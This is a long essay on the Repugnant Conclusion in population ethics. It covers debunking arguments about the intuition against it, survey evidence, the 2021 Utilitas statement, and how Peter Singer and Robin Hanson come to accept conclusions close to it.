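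For any group of happy people, the second claim implies that some number of slightly bad lives, say a trillion, would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than the trillion slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy people too. The same reasoning applies to a larger or happier group, because we can always increase the number of slightly bad lives.

The most serious problem with the threshold view is that it seems to make extinction desirable. If humanity continues, someone will almost certainly have a life below the threshold, and on this view no amount of future happiness could make up for that. A defender could set the threshold so low that such a life may never occur. The view is also only about which outcomes are better, so it doesn't by itself imply that anyone should cause extinction. But many people would still reject the claim that extinction would be better.

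Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, which can seem to support the threshold view, may be better evidence about how to treat people than about how to rank outcomes. In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because it is wrong to use the child in this way. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's happiness no longer depending on her misery, he does not find it obvious that the citizens should give up their happiness to rescue her.

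Giving up completeness helps little. The argument then shows only that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, so ten billion tortured lives could be a tiny fraction of all future lives.

One could avoid these results by rejecting the first claim and accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that enough lives almost worth living are worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. Total utilitarianism implies this, because slight harms add up just as slight benefits do. Some people find it as repugnant as the original, but Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they cannot see why it is repugnant.

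Rejecting the second claim has a different drawback. Some lives would then be so good that adding them could justify adding any number of slightly bad lives. Nebel's two-part measure of welfare allows this, since the good lives contain important goods and the slightly bad ones involve only trivial harms. Mogensen notes that this issue may affect how we judge the actual world. A cod can produce a million young, almost all of which die before reproducing. If their short lives are slightly worse than nothing and the second claim is true, there could be enough of them to make the world bad on balance. If the claim is false, the best human lives might outweigh any number of these short lives.

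## Whether the intuition against it can be trusted

The case against total utilitarianism rests largely on the judgement that Z is worse than A. Huemer grants that it can be rational to reject an argument without finding its flaw. Zeno's paradoxes seem to prove that nothing moves, and people who cannot say what is wrong with them still know that things move. Someone who is equally sure that Z is worse than A could likewise reject the arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion.

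But intuitions can be wrong, and Huemer lists five signs that one needs revising: it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions; several independent arguments count against it; no satisfactory theory explains why it would be true; a natural theory explains why the opposite would be true; and we can explain how a bias or mistake might have produced it. Huemer thinks the intuition against Z shows all five. Explanations like the fifth are the basis of debunking arguments, which try to show that we would hold a belief whether or not it was true.

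Tännsjö calls this kind of scrutiny "cognitive psychotherapy". Some intuitions disappear once we learn where they came from. Others persist but stop counting as evidence, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows optics. He concedes that neither result would give anyone the opposite intuition, that Z is better. People who believe this have probably derived it from a theory such as total utilitarianism, so their belief is no evidence for the theory, and a successful debunking would leave only the arguments for and against the conclusion.

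### Numbers too large to picture

Broome warned against trusting intuitions that depend on appreciating very large numbers, because we imagine all numbers beyond a certain size in much the same way. Huemer illustrates this with a joke about a man who panics on hearing that the Sun will burn out in five billion years, and relaxes when he learns that it isn't five million. Studies of charitable giving support Broome's point. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) mentions one in which people were willing to pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

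When we picture A and Z, we probably respond to how well each person lives and hardly at all to how many people there are. But Z is supposed to be better because it has more people. If we would overlook the number of people whether or not it mattered, our reaction is poor evidence that it doesn't matter.

Parfit (2016) replied that opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion do not need to imagine any particular number. They believe that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good lives, and we can understand this belief without picturing trillions of people.

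Understanding a belief doesn't make it reliable, however. Huemer asks us to imagine folding a sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. Someone could fully understand and firmly believe the claim that no number of folds would make the paper thick enough to reach the Moon, even though 44 would be enough. The analogy is limited, though, because we can check the paper's thickness by multiplying. Multiplying settles the comparison between A and Z only if the value of lives adds up in the same way, which the critics deny.

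Smaller numbers provide a better test. Suppose we compare one person at welfare level 100 with 2,000 people at 0.1. The larger group has twice the total welfare, and 2,000 people are not hard to picture. Anyone who still prefers the one excellent life can't be doing so only because the numbers are too big to picture.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, instead attributes the intuition to confusion about extreme trade-offs. This explanation also covers the smaller example, where each of the 2,000 lives has only a thousandth of the welfare of the excellent one. But if extreme trade-offs simply confused us, we might expect mistakes in both directions, whereas most critics consistently favour the smaller, happier population. The explanation therefore also needs a reason why the confusion leads people to favour quality over numbers.

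Some people think that no length of mild pleasure could be better than fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer replaces the fifty years with a single second. A thousand years of mild pleasure then seems better, and he infers that the original judgement came from our difficulty in grasping very long periods. A lexical theorist could answer that a second is too short for a friendship or a symphony, so the shorter example leaves out the goods that are supposed to be superior.

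### Imagining ourselves in A

Another explanation is that people imagine living in each world and ask which they would prefer. Almost anyone would rather live in A, but they are comparing only how well one person would live in each world. Huemer argues that this preference cannot settle whether the number of people matters, because it doesn't depend on that number.

Tännsjö adds that someone who chooses Z will probably live there, while someone who chooses A probably won't live at all. If A has ten billion people and Z has twenty trillion, there is one place in A for every 2,000 in Z. In an earlier paper he proposed comparing the certainty of living in Z with a small chance of living in A and otherwise ceasing to exist. At the welfare levels used above, a 1 in 2,000 chance of level 100 has an expected value of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 guaranteed in Z.

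This corrected comparison also relies on disputed assumptions. It treats missing out on existence as a loss of welfare, which many person-affecting theorists reject. It also assumes that what is best for each possible person, given her chances, is best overall, which Nebel's critics deny. We can set self-interest aside by supposing that A and Z are distant worlds in which we could never live. Someone who still thinks A is better must have some other reason.

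Huemer also suspects a bias towards people who actually exist. He imagines a couple considering a third child, who would have a life well worth living but would leave them slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to have the child. They have her anyway, and twenty years later the friend says it would have been better if their daughter had never been born. Huemer observes that we accept fairly weak reasons against creating someone, but demand very strong ones before we regret the existence of someone who is already here.

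This may show that we undervalue possible people, but our affection for Sally and the rudeness of the remark also help explain our reaction. The bias also doesn't explain a preference for A over Z when both populations are merely possible and share no members.

### Adding up small goods

People may also fail to see how small quantities accumulate. In a 1978 study by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, people were more willing to wear seatbelts when they learned the risk of injury over a lifetime of driving than when they learned the risk per trip. Huemer thinks a similar mistake leads people to believe that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. If that were true, he argues, no amount of inconvenience could be as bad as a death either, and we should lower speed limits drastically to save a few lives, which hardly anyone supports. If we made every change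 that saved a life by sacrificing some convenience or entertainment, few people would want to live in the resulting society.

But each person in that society would have lost nearly all of life's pleasures, so the example shows that small losses can add up to a large one within a life. A critic of the Repugnant Conclusion can accept this and still deny that tiny benefits to separate people add up to something better than A. The seatbelt study has the same limitation, since the risks of many trips accumulate for the same driver.

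### Are ordinary lives barely worth living?

Perhaps people think of lives barely worth living as bad ones. Huemer points out that any realistic life mixes many goods and bads, so we could easily confuse a life at −1 with one at 2. In a population as large as Z, this small mistake would reverse total utilitarianism's ranking. We may also misjudge simpler lives. If we imagine someone who feels nothing but constant mild pleasure, we may think we would find that life boring or meaningless, and so react badly to a life that was supposed to be slightly good.

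Ryberg (2004), in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, makes the bolder claim that even privileged people's lives are often close to neutral. He argues that much of an ordinary day is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that the good experiences in the rest do not greatly outweigh the bad. People overrate their lives, he says, because they remember selectively, have evolved a strong drive to preserve themselves, and adapt their preferences to what they have. Tännsjö likewise suggests that lives in Z may be much like ordinary ones, with ups and downs that add up to about +1.

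If so, Z would resemble a vast version of a prosperous modern society, which few people would call repugnant. Tännsjö imagines a case in which A consists of the last ten billion people, who use up the remaining resources and live superbly. In Z, humanity conserves its resources and continues for millions of years, with lives that are poor but worth living. He thinks the intuition against Z might then disappear. However, this example adds early extinction to A, and many people care about humanity's survival apart from the sum of welfare.

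In another of his examples, people in A live much as people in Z do, but for many hundreds of years, and their welfare is greater only because their lives are longer. It is then far from obvious that A is better. Cases like this suggest that the aversion to the Repugnant Conclusion depends on what people in A have that people in Z lack. They do not show that the aversion is mistaken when lives in A are richer and not just longer.

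The claim about ordinary lives also implies that an early death is a small loss. If an ordinary life is at +1 on a scale where lives in A are at 100, someone who dies halfway through loses about half a point, as much as a person in A would lose by falling from 100 to 99.5. Most people think an early death is a much greater loss than that. Ryberg considers this objection, along with objections based on the rarity of suicide and people's general preference for being awake over being unconscious. He answers that these attitudes reflect biological drives and attachment to goals more than an accurate estimate of happiness.

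This answer will appeal mainly to hedonists. Someone who thinks that achievement, friendship and knowledge are good in themselves can agree that many hours of a life are emotionally neutral and still hold that the life is very good. And if ordinary lives are near zero, a slight overestimate of their value would mean that many are below it. Tännsjö accepts that many may be. A total utilitarian who agrees must doubt whether a larger population of people like us would be an improvement, so making Z seem familiar in this way weakens the case for creating more people in the actual world.

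Lowering our estimate of ordinary lives makes Z less alarming, but it also leaves the comparison with A unchanged. If our own lives are at +1, those in A are a hundred times as good, and Tännsjö admits that he has difficulty imagining them. Giving up A would then mean losing something far better than anything we know. Moreover, a typical life in a rich country is only one kind of life close to zero. Parfit's life of muzak and potatoes is another, and telling people that their own lives are close to neutral gives them no new reason to find that one acceptable.

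### Doubts about the premises

The arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion also depend on intuitions, and some of these may be open to the same doubts. At each step of the spectrum argument, we are supposed to accept a 5 percent drop in welfare in exchange for ten times as many people. If people neglect small quantities, they may accept the trade because the drop seems negligible, without noticing that 90 such drops remove 99 percent of the original welfare. The later steps also involve far more people than Z has to contain, so anyone who distrusts intuitions about large numbers should also distrust judgements about those steps.

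A defender can reply that ignoring numbers would make each step look worse, since the larger population is the only thing in its favour. People who accept the steps do so despite this bias. This reply is convincing for the first few steps, where a drop from 100 to 95 or from 95 to 90 is easy to understand, but less so near the end, where most of us have no clear reaction and are probably just extending a pattern.

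Huemer's proof is less open to this objection. He calls benign addition an improvement because everyone affected has reason to be glad of it, and that reason is the same for ten newcomers as for ten trillion. Few people would question his other principle, Non-anti-egalitarianism, in the abstract, but many will hesitate when it favours a change in which a million people fall from 101 to 3 so that 99 million others can rise from 1 to 3. A critic can ask why we should trust our reaction to the principle more than our reaction to the case.

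Huemer would answer that the hesitation comes from the same difficulty in adding up small benefits. But he needs evidence of this error besides the intuition's conflict with his principles, since the critic could equally use that conflict to argue that the principles are mistaken.

### What surveys have found

Parfit believed that most people would find the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept, but Tännsjö is not certain that they do. Caviola and colleagues investigated related judgements in nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited online. One experiment came fairly close to comparing a population at level 100 with a much larger one at level 1, but none made that exact comparison.

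The 461 participants in its final sample saw a happiness scale from −100 (extreme unhappiness) to +100 (extreme happiness), with 0 as neutral. They judged which of two civilisations would be better if only one could come into existence. For 213 of them, everyone in both civilisations was happy, and the smaller one always had 1,000 people at +100. The other 248 compared unhappy civilisations, and the table leaves out their answers. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages of resources. Some participants had to answer quickly from their first reaction, and others had to think hard. They answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller civilisation was definitely better) to 7 (the larger one was definitely better), with 4 meaning that the two were equally good.

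| Larger civilisation | Its total (smaller one: 100,000) | Average answer, quick | Average answer, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 9 million | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 7 million | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 5 million | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 50 million | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 50 billion | 2.91 | 3.55 |

On average, the participants who compared happy civilisations would accept a fall in happiness from 100 to 90 for the sake of more people, but not a fall to 50. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion moved the average answer by less than a third of a point. Caviola and colleagues infer that people would probably deny that any number of lives at +1 could be better than lives at +100. We would expect population size to have this small an effect if people cannot grasp large numbers, but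 also if they believe that numbers cannot make up for a large loss of quality, so the result does not decide between Huemer and Parfit.

The experiments do cast doubt on two of the other explanations. A life at 50 is halfway to the best on the scale, so participants could prefer the smaller population without mistaking lives barely worth living for bad ones. However, of the 622 people recruited for this experiment, 159 failed a question about what level 0 meant, including 96 who thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The main results exclude those who failed, but the pattern was the same with everyone included.

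Poor arithmetic does not explain the preference either. Another experiment, with 825 participants, included a choice between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40. Both populations total 240,000, but participants clearly preferred the smaller one. Only 47 percent recognised that the totals were equal, but the preference remained among those who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly.

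A third experiment gives more reason to distrust the intuition. Its 482 participants compared a population of 1,000 people with one that added 1,000 others. When the original people were at −100 and the added people at −90, participants tended to judge the larger population better, although it contained 1,000 more people in terrible suffering. This judgement is close to the verdict in Hell Three that Parfit used against average utilitarianism. If people prefer A to Z because they attend to the average, that preference has the same source as this judgement, which few philosophers would defend.

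But the same experiment also counts against one of the premises. Participants rejected a case of mere addition, preferring a population of 1,000 people at +100 to one with the same people plus 1,000 others at +10, even though the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet. Yet when asked in general terms whether it is good for happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the average, participants said that it is, which supports Parfit's and Huemer's arguments. In this experiment and the first one, reflection led participants to favour average happiness less, but in the hardest cases they still preferred smaller, happier populations.

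Caviola and colleagues also review two questionnaire studies by Dean Spears. In the first, from 2017, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. Forty-six percent preferred the larger population when the lives were excellent, and 35 percent did when the lives were good. When the lives were bad, 69 percent preferred the smaller population. Only 12 percent were indifferent to size, as an average utilitarian would be. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so worries about crowding may have influenced the results.

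In his 2019 study, participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 percent thought both a life full of happiness and a life full of suffering were morally relevant, while 15 percent thought only the life of suffering was. Caviola and colleagues similarly found that people judged adding a happy person to be good, which counts against the view that creating happy people is neutral.

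In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, a review commissioned by The Unjournal, Bruers (2025) warns that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some of the results seem contradictory. He has only weak confidence in the finding about adding happy people, because he expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they can choose from. They might be less keen on adding happy lives if they saw that doing so led towards the Repugnant Conclusion. A second Unjournal evaluator questioned the step from average responses to claims about what "people believe".

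An older study shows how much responses can depend on wording. Starmans and Bloom (2015) found that the vast majority of participants preferred one person at happiness level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. Level 1 on their scale meant "very sad", so, as Caviola and colleagues note, participants may have thought that those fifteen lives were worse than nothing. If so, a total utilitarian would agree with them, and their preference would not be a rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion.

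Surveys can test whether an intuition is as common as philosophers assume, and whether it changes when people reflect or understand the question better. They cannot establish whether Z is worse than A, because a majority could share a bias, and participants who spend a few minutes on an unfamiliar question have not considered the arguments on either side. Inconsistencies in people's answers matter more than how many people give each answer. If people accept a principle in general but reject it in an example, at least one of those judgements is mistaken.

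### The statement of 2021

In April 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published a short statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Broome, Greaves, Ng, Spears and Tännsjö. Zuber and colleagues argued that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They agreed on three points:

1. The fact that a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that the theory is inadequate.
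2. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of theories matter too, and may turn out to be decisive.

The statement does not endorse or oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy, and it takes no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. Someone could therefore sign it and still regard the conclusion as a serious drawback of the total view. But the statement's first point rules out treating the conclusion as so obviously false that any theory implying it must fail.

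The signatories agree for different reasons, and some reject arguments that others accept. Some distrust the intuition for reasons like Huemer's. Others take the impossibility theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Others hold person-affecting views, on which Z may be no worse than A if the two contain different people. Another group points out that real populations are limited in size, so theories that imply the Repugnant Conclusion may agree with theories that avoid it in every decision anyone will actually face. They think those decisions may be a better test of a theory than an impossible choice between A and Z.

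Still others doubt that the conclusion is well defined. We may be unable to say which lives are worth living without relying on context or on a complete ranking of populations. If so, we cannot first identify lives barely worth living and then use them to test the ranking. This would remove the objection to total utilitarianism, but it would also be a problem for the theory, which needs a neutral level too.

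Some readers complained that the statement offered authority in place of argument. It summarises reasons that its authors and others had already published, and adds little except the number and standing of its signatories. Its authors did not survey a representative group of experts, so the 29 signatures do not show how many equally qualified people disagree. One critic feared that junior researchers might drop good work on the subject because senior colleagues had declared that the subject received too much attention.

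Defenders answered that summaries are useful when a field has been slow to respond to existing arguments, and that researchers should be able to discuss whether their field is neglecting other problems. The complaint is fair if anyone cites the statement as evidence that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, which the statement does not claim. Critics of total utilitarianism have often treated the conclusion's falsehood as common ground, and the complaint is weaker if the statement is cited only to show that many specialists do not.

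Zuber and colleagues end with a remark from Parfit's 2017 paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. They report that he called his earlier reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion a "mistake", because "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." They do not claim that he came to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and they say that he might never have agreed with their three points.

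The remark still fits poorly with his defence of imprecision a year earlier, when he excused his implausible verdict on B and Raised A Plus on the grounds that it was less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. By the standard in the later remark, he would need a reason for that verdict other than that it helps him avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

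## How Singer and Hanson come to accept it

Peter Singer, the Australian moral philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), has for most of his career followed a rule much like the one in Parfit's later remark. When he cannot fault an argument, he tends to accept its conclusion, however unwelcome. He now holds premises that imply the Repugnant Conclusion, though when he discusses Parfit's example he does not go as far as saying that Z is better than A. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, thinks that most poor people have lives worth living, and he expects the future to contain vast numbers of poor people. He has welcomed a future that looks like Z, but his reasons don't fully commit him to Parfit's conclusion.

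### Singer's changing views

Singer did not accept the Repugnant Conclusion at first. In *A Utilitarian Population Principle* (1976), he tried to defend what he later called the prior existence view, a kind of person-affecting view. Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, quotes Singer's definition of it as the view that we count only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. Parfit replied to Singer's 1976 paper in the same volume, and Singer later wrote that the reply had changed his mind.

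Taken strictly, the prior existence view gives a couple no reason to avoid having a child they know will suffer without relief, because the child will exist only if they decide to have it. In his textbook *Practical Ethics*, Singer writes that creating a miserable being does seem bad, and that it is then hard to explain why creating a happy one isn't good. That amounts to rejecting the procreation asymmetry. Anyone who agrees with him must also agree that, other things being equal, each person in Z makes the world a little better.

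*Practical Ethics* went through three editions, and Singer's view of how to count new beings changed from one to the next.

| Year | Work | Singer's view of new beings |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | *A Utilitarian Population Principle* | Count only those who exist or will exist anyway |
| 1979 | *Practical Ethics*, first edition | Perhaps use the total view for beings without self-consciousness and the prior existence view for self-conscious ones |
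| 1993 | Second edition | Use one theory, based on preferences, for all sentient beings |
| 2011 | Third edition | Keep that theory, but count the happiness in new lives as a separate good |
| 2014 | *The Point of View of the Universe* | Count only happiness and suffering |

Singer's tentative combination of 1979 would have implied a Repugnant Conclusion for simple animals but not for people. Enough barely contented fish could be better than fewer very contented ones, while people with drab lives would count only if they were going to exist anyway. Persson notes that Singer dropped the idea in the preface to the second edition.

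### Whether one being can replace another

Singer wanted two theories because he was trying to settle a question about killing. Leslie Stephen argued in the nineteenth century that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. If this is right, a farmer who kills a pig painlessly and raises another has done no harm on balance. Singer calls a being replaceable when this reasoning applies to it. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, defines a replaceable being more fully as one that it can be permissible to kill painlessly, provided that one also creates another whose life will contain at least as much good as the first would still have had.

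Suppose a hen has 5 points of happiness ahead of it. If a farmer kills it and hatches another that also gets 5 points, the total stays the same. On the total view, the comparison between A and Z is similar, except that nobody has to die. Happiness in one life can, on this view, make up for missing happiness in another, and a thousand drab lives in Z make up for each excellent life in A.

Singer first applied the idea to animals that have no conception of themselves as having a future. By 1985 he had accepted that it must also hold for human beings at a similar mental level, including newborn infants, and critics have attacked him for this claim more than for any other. But he wanted to deny that persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and to some degree rational, are replaceable. At the time he was a preference utilitarian, like his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare, and thought that what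 matters is whether beings get what they want. A person normally wants to go on living. Killing her frustrates that desire, and Singer held that the birth of someone else does not adequately compensate for this.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a gap in this argument when he reviewed the first edition. Preference utilitarians allow one person's desires to outweigh another's. If existing people's desires can outweigh someone's desire to live, Hart asked, why can't a newly created person's? It would then be no worse to kill one person and create another who has an equally strong desire to live and gets to satisfy it.

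Singer answered with the debit view of preferences, which holds that creating a preference is like entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. He pointed out that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. Satisfying a new person's desires only brings the ledger back to zero, so it cannot compensate for a frustrated desire to live.

Taken alone, the debit view would also block the Repugnant Conclusion. But suppose each person forms a hundred equally strong preferences in her life and satisfies ninety-nine. The debit view would score each of these fortunate people at −1, for the one preference left unsatisfied. Z would be worse than A because it contains more unsatisfied preferences, but A would also be worse than a world with nobody in it, which is very hard to accept.

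Singer saw that he seemed to be committed to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. To avoid this, he added a second kind of value in the third edition, one that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. On this view, new lives contain happiness, and perhaps love, friendship and knowledge, which are good whether or not anybody wanted them beforehand. Singer admitted that he was giving up one of the great advantages of a utilitarianism with a single value, which is that its defenders never have to explain how to trade one value against another.

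McMahan argues that no way of making this trade gives Singer what he wants. Suppose that frustrating one person's desire to live counts as −1,000, and that a new life adds 100 points of happiness after subtracting the new person's own frustrated desires. Creating eleven new people then outweighs killing one, so persons are still replaceable. Singer could reply that no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated preference. But every new person will have some frustrated preferences, so the happiness in her life could never justify creating her, and his view would again imply antinatalism.

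The same choice determines how the 2011 theory ranks A and Z. If happiness can never outweigh frustration, neither population is better than an empty world. If it can, a life in Z has a small positive value once we subtract the frustrations, and enough such lives are better than A. Singer added a second value to explain why having children is permissible, but with that value his theory can again imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

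McMahan also thinks the debit view is wrong about what desires do for people. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if a person is going to be alive anyway, and categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, while wanting to write a novel or see one's children grow up is categorical. People are born without desires and acquire the categorical ones as they mature. If acquiring and satisfying a desire were never better than never having had it, nobody could gain any well-being from getting what they wanted, and people could only be badly off or neutral.

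Someone might answer that we welcome new desires because they serve an older one, such as the desire to go on having a good life. McMahan replies that on the debit view a good life can only consist in satisfying the desires one already has, so the answer relies on another idea of what is good for people. This objection seems decisive against the debit view as a complete account of welfare. It is less of a problem for Singer once he recognises happiness as a separate good, but then he faces McMahan's dilemma about trading happiness off against the satisfaction of desires.

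Singer also argued for replaceability from the Non-Identity Problem. Parfit had judged that failing to cure a child is no worse than failing to have a different, healthier child instead, and Singer inferred that what we do by creating beings can matter as much as what we do to existing ones. McMahan thinks this use of the problem is mistaken. One reason to doubt Singer's inference is that both of Parfit's cases are about making a future life go better, and neither involves ending a life. Someone can treat the two cases alike and still think that creating a new life cannot make up for a death.

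McMahan thinks that some animals and some human beings are replaceable in some circumstances, and that persons are not, but he defends both claims on different grounds from Singer's.

### From preferences to happiness

Singer gave up preference utilitarianism in the early 2010s, and explained why in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. People often want things that turn out badly for them, so Hare had proposed counting only the preferences they would have if they were informed and calm. Singer came to agree with Sidgwick that we must then ask what there is reason to want, and that the answer is happiness. He and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued for this position in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which explains and defends Sidgwick's ethics.

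The change removed Singer's main obstacle to accepting the total view. Sidgwick's rule for population was to maximize total happiness, and a defender of Sidgwick needs a special reason to depart from it. While still a preference utilitarian, Singer had also written that hedonistic utilitarianism makes persons replaceable, other things being equal, and he had counted this against it.

A 2023 exchange with the economist Tyler Cowen indicates how far Singer had moved. Cowen imagined aliens who would do away with humanity and be happier on Earth than we are, and said he knew of no utilitarian who would side with them. Singer said he would, provided, among other conditions, that the aliens gave full weight to human interests and had done their calculations correctly. When Cowen weakened the case, so that the aliens were simply happier and would run the planet better, Singer still sided with them,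 in effect allowing a happier population to replace eight billion persons.

Cowen then asked whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if intelligent aliens lived somewhere out of reach. Singer answered that it would be the same loss, because the same amount of happiness would disappear. Cowen described this as "linear and separable", and Singer agreed. Singer also said that nothing is special about the last sentient beings in the universe, except that once they died, nobody would be left to repopulate it. These answers rule out average utilitarianism and the diminishing-value theories, which are not separable.

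Carroll asked Singer whether four people's happiness has to count for twice as much as two people's. Singer himself brought up Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes. He mentioned diminishing-value theories as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but objected that it isn't clear why the value of additional happiness should fall, or how quickly. He concluded that it is better to say the happiness of four people is twice as good as that of two at the same level.

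The case of doubling the number of equally happy people does not settle how to compare people at different levels of happiness. For that, Singer needs to put intense and mild happiness on one scale, which he seems willing to do. Carroll asked whether it could be right to make one person much less happy to make many others each slightly happier. Singer said that if we know the total gain is greater and there are no further bad effects, this "could well be" what we ought to do. Given both answers, the Repugnant Conclusion follows by the same multiplication that derives it from total utilitarianism.

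Singer also cannot easily defend A over Z by appealing to the best things in life. He told Carroll that knowledge, freedom and justice matter only as means to more happiness and less suffering. On this view, the loss of Mozart in Z matters only because people lose the enjoyment of his music.

One of Singer's reservations is about how pain compares with pleasure. He sometimes asks audiences whether they would accept a fairy's offer of an hour of the greatest pleasure they have ever had, followed by an hour of their worst pain. Most people refuse, and Singer infers that the worst pains are further below neutral than the greatest pleasures are above it. This doesn't count against drab Z, which contains no agony. It does make some other trades harder to justify, including the one in the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but with any fixed extra weight for suffering, enough drab lives still outweigh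 the agony.

Singer's other reservation concerns risk. Cowen described a gamble with a 51 percent chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the one we have. Each round multiplies the expected total happiness by 1.02, so someone who maximises expected happiness should keep playing. After ten rounds, the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840. Singer called this a baffling problem and did not claim to solve it, but he thought it was more a problem about gambling than about utilitarianism. He is therefore unsure how to act on sums of happiness when outcomes are uncertain, but this doesn't change his view about adding up known amounts.

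In practice he is even more cautious. When Cowen asked whether eight billion people are too many, Singer said the answer depends on what technology allows and on how we compare human lives with those of the animals we displace. He said he could give the utilitarian answer to such large questions but could not make much progress on them. He doesn't separate the ranking of outcomes from what we ought to do as sharply as Parfit did, because he thinks right actions are those with the best consequences. On his view, if Z is better, anyone who could bring it about ought to do so.

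### What Singer's distrust of intuitions can show

Singer told Carroll that he readily accepts counterintuitive conclusions because he doubts that our intuitions track moral truth. Some intuitions come from culture, especially from religious teachings that took shape in very different circumstances. Others are products of evolution. For example, almost everyone thinks incest is wrong, and Singer suggests that groups that avoided it had healthier children. That explains why the belief is so common, but it gives no reason to condemn sex between two adult siblings who use contraception.

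This suspicion is more general than the biases Huemer cited against the intuition about Z, and it fits the case less well. Our ancestors never had to choose between a small happy population and an enormous drab one, so evolution can't have directly selected for an opinion about that choice. If the aversion to Z is an evolutionary accident, Singer still needs to explain how it came about, for example by citing our difficulty with large numbers.

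Singer can't reject every intuition, because his own theory starts from some. *The Point of View of the Universe* proposes three tests for which ones to keep. The belief must seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers must agree with it independently, and it must have no plausible explanation as the product of evolution or another process unrelated to truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence passes. Under this principle, each person's good matters equally from an impartial standpoint. Evolution is unlikely to have led us to care as much about strangers as about our own children.

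The belief that Z is worse than A does badly on the second test, since careful thinkers disagree about it, and perhaps on the third. But to argue against it, Singer needs the premise that small amounts of happiness in separate lives add up without limit to more than any number of excellent lives. This premise also does badly, since careful thinkers disagree about it and nobody learns from the experience of her own pleasures how to combine them with other people's. Nor does it follow from impartiality, which requires only that we give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness, whoever has them. A lexical theorist or an average utilitarian can be completely impartial and still reject the premise. So Singer's distrust of intuitions weakens an objection to the total view, but he still needs a separate argument that happiness adds up in this way.

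### Hanson's poor but numerous future

Hanson starts from a forecast rather than a moral principle. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulations, or ems. An em is software that simulates a particular human brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. He treats ems as people with feelings and expects trillions of them, most copied from fewer than a thousand unusually productive humans.

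Competition makes ems poor. Once an em can do a job, copying it is cheap. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Each new copy lowers wages a little, until they barely cover the cost of computer hardware, energy and cooling. Most ems then work for most of their waking hours and have little to spare. Thomas Malthus expected human wages to settle near subsistence for a similar reason, although people take decades to raise children and firms could copy ems in moments.

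Subsistence describes what people can afford, not how good their lives are. *Good News About Subsistence*, a Bet On It reply to Hanson, cautions readers about the word. In its version of the long run, children become so expensive that the average person can physically support only two. That stops the population from growing, but nobody need be starving. Ems can be even further from our picture of destitution, because they live in virtual worlds where comfortable surroundings cost very little, and nobody has to program them to feel hungry or cold.

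A post on the Bayesian Investor Blog goes further. If minds are software, designers could make a mind that is very happy with the few computing cycles it can afford. People suffer when they have less than they evolved to use, and the writer thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant because it preserves this cruelty of evolution. A civilisation able to redesign its minds would not have to choose between high total and high average welfare. If this is possible, a vast population at subsistence could have lives like those in A rather than those in Parfit's Z.

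Hanson linked to that post from *Poor Folks Do Smile* (2009), in which he defends the lives of the poor as they are. He thinks poor people, including the many who have lived near subsistence through most of history, have usually had lives worth living. In an online exchange, he told a critic of his forecasts that the critic seemed to regard the typical human life in history as not worth living. Hanson argued that the critic, who presumably valued his own life, would then have to see people like himself as rare exceptions, and might wonder whether his existence could justify all the suffering of the ancestors who led to it. The critic answered that he would prefer better lives to more lives.

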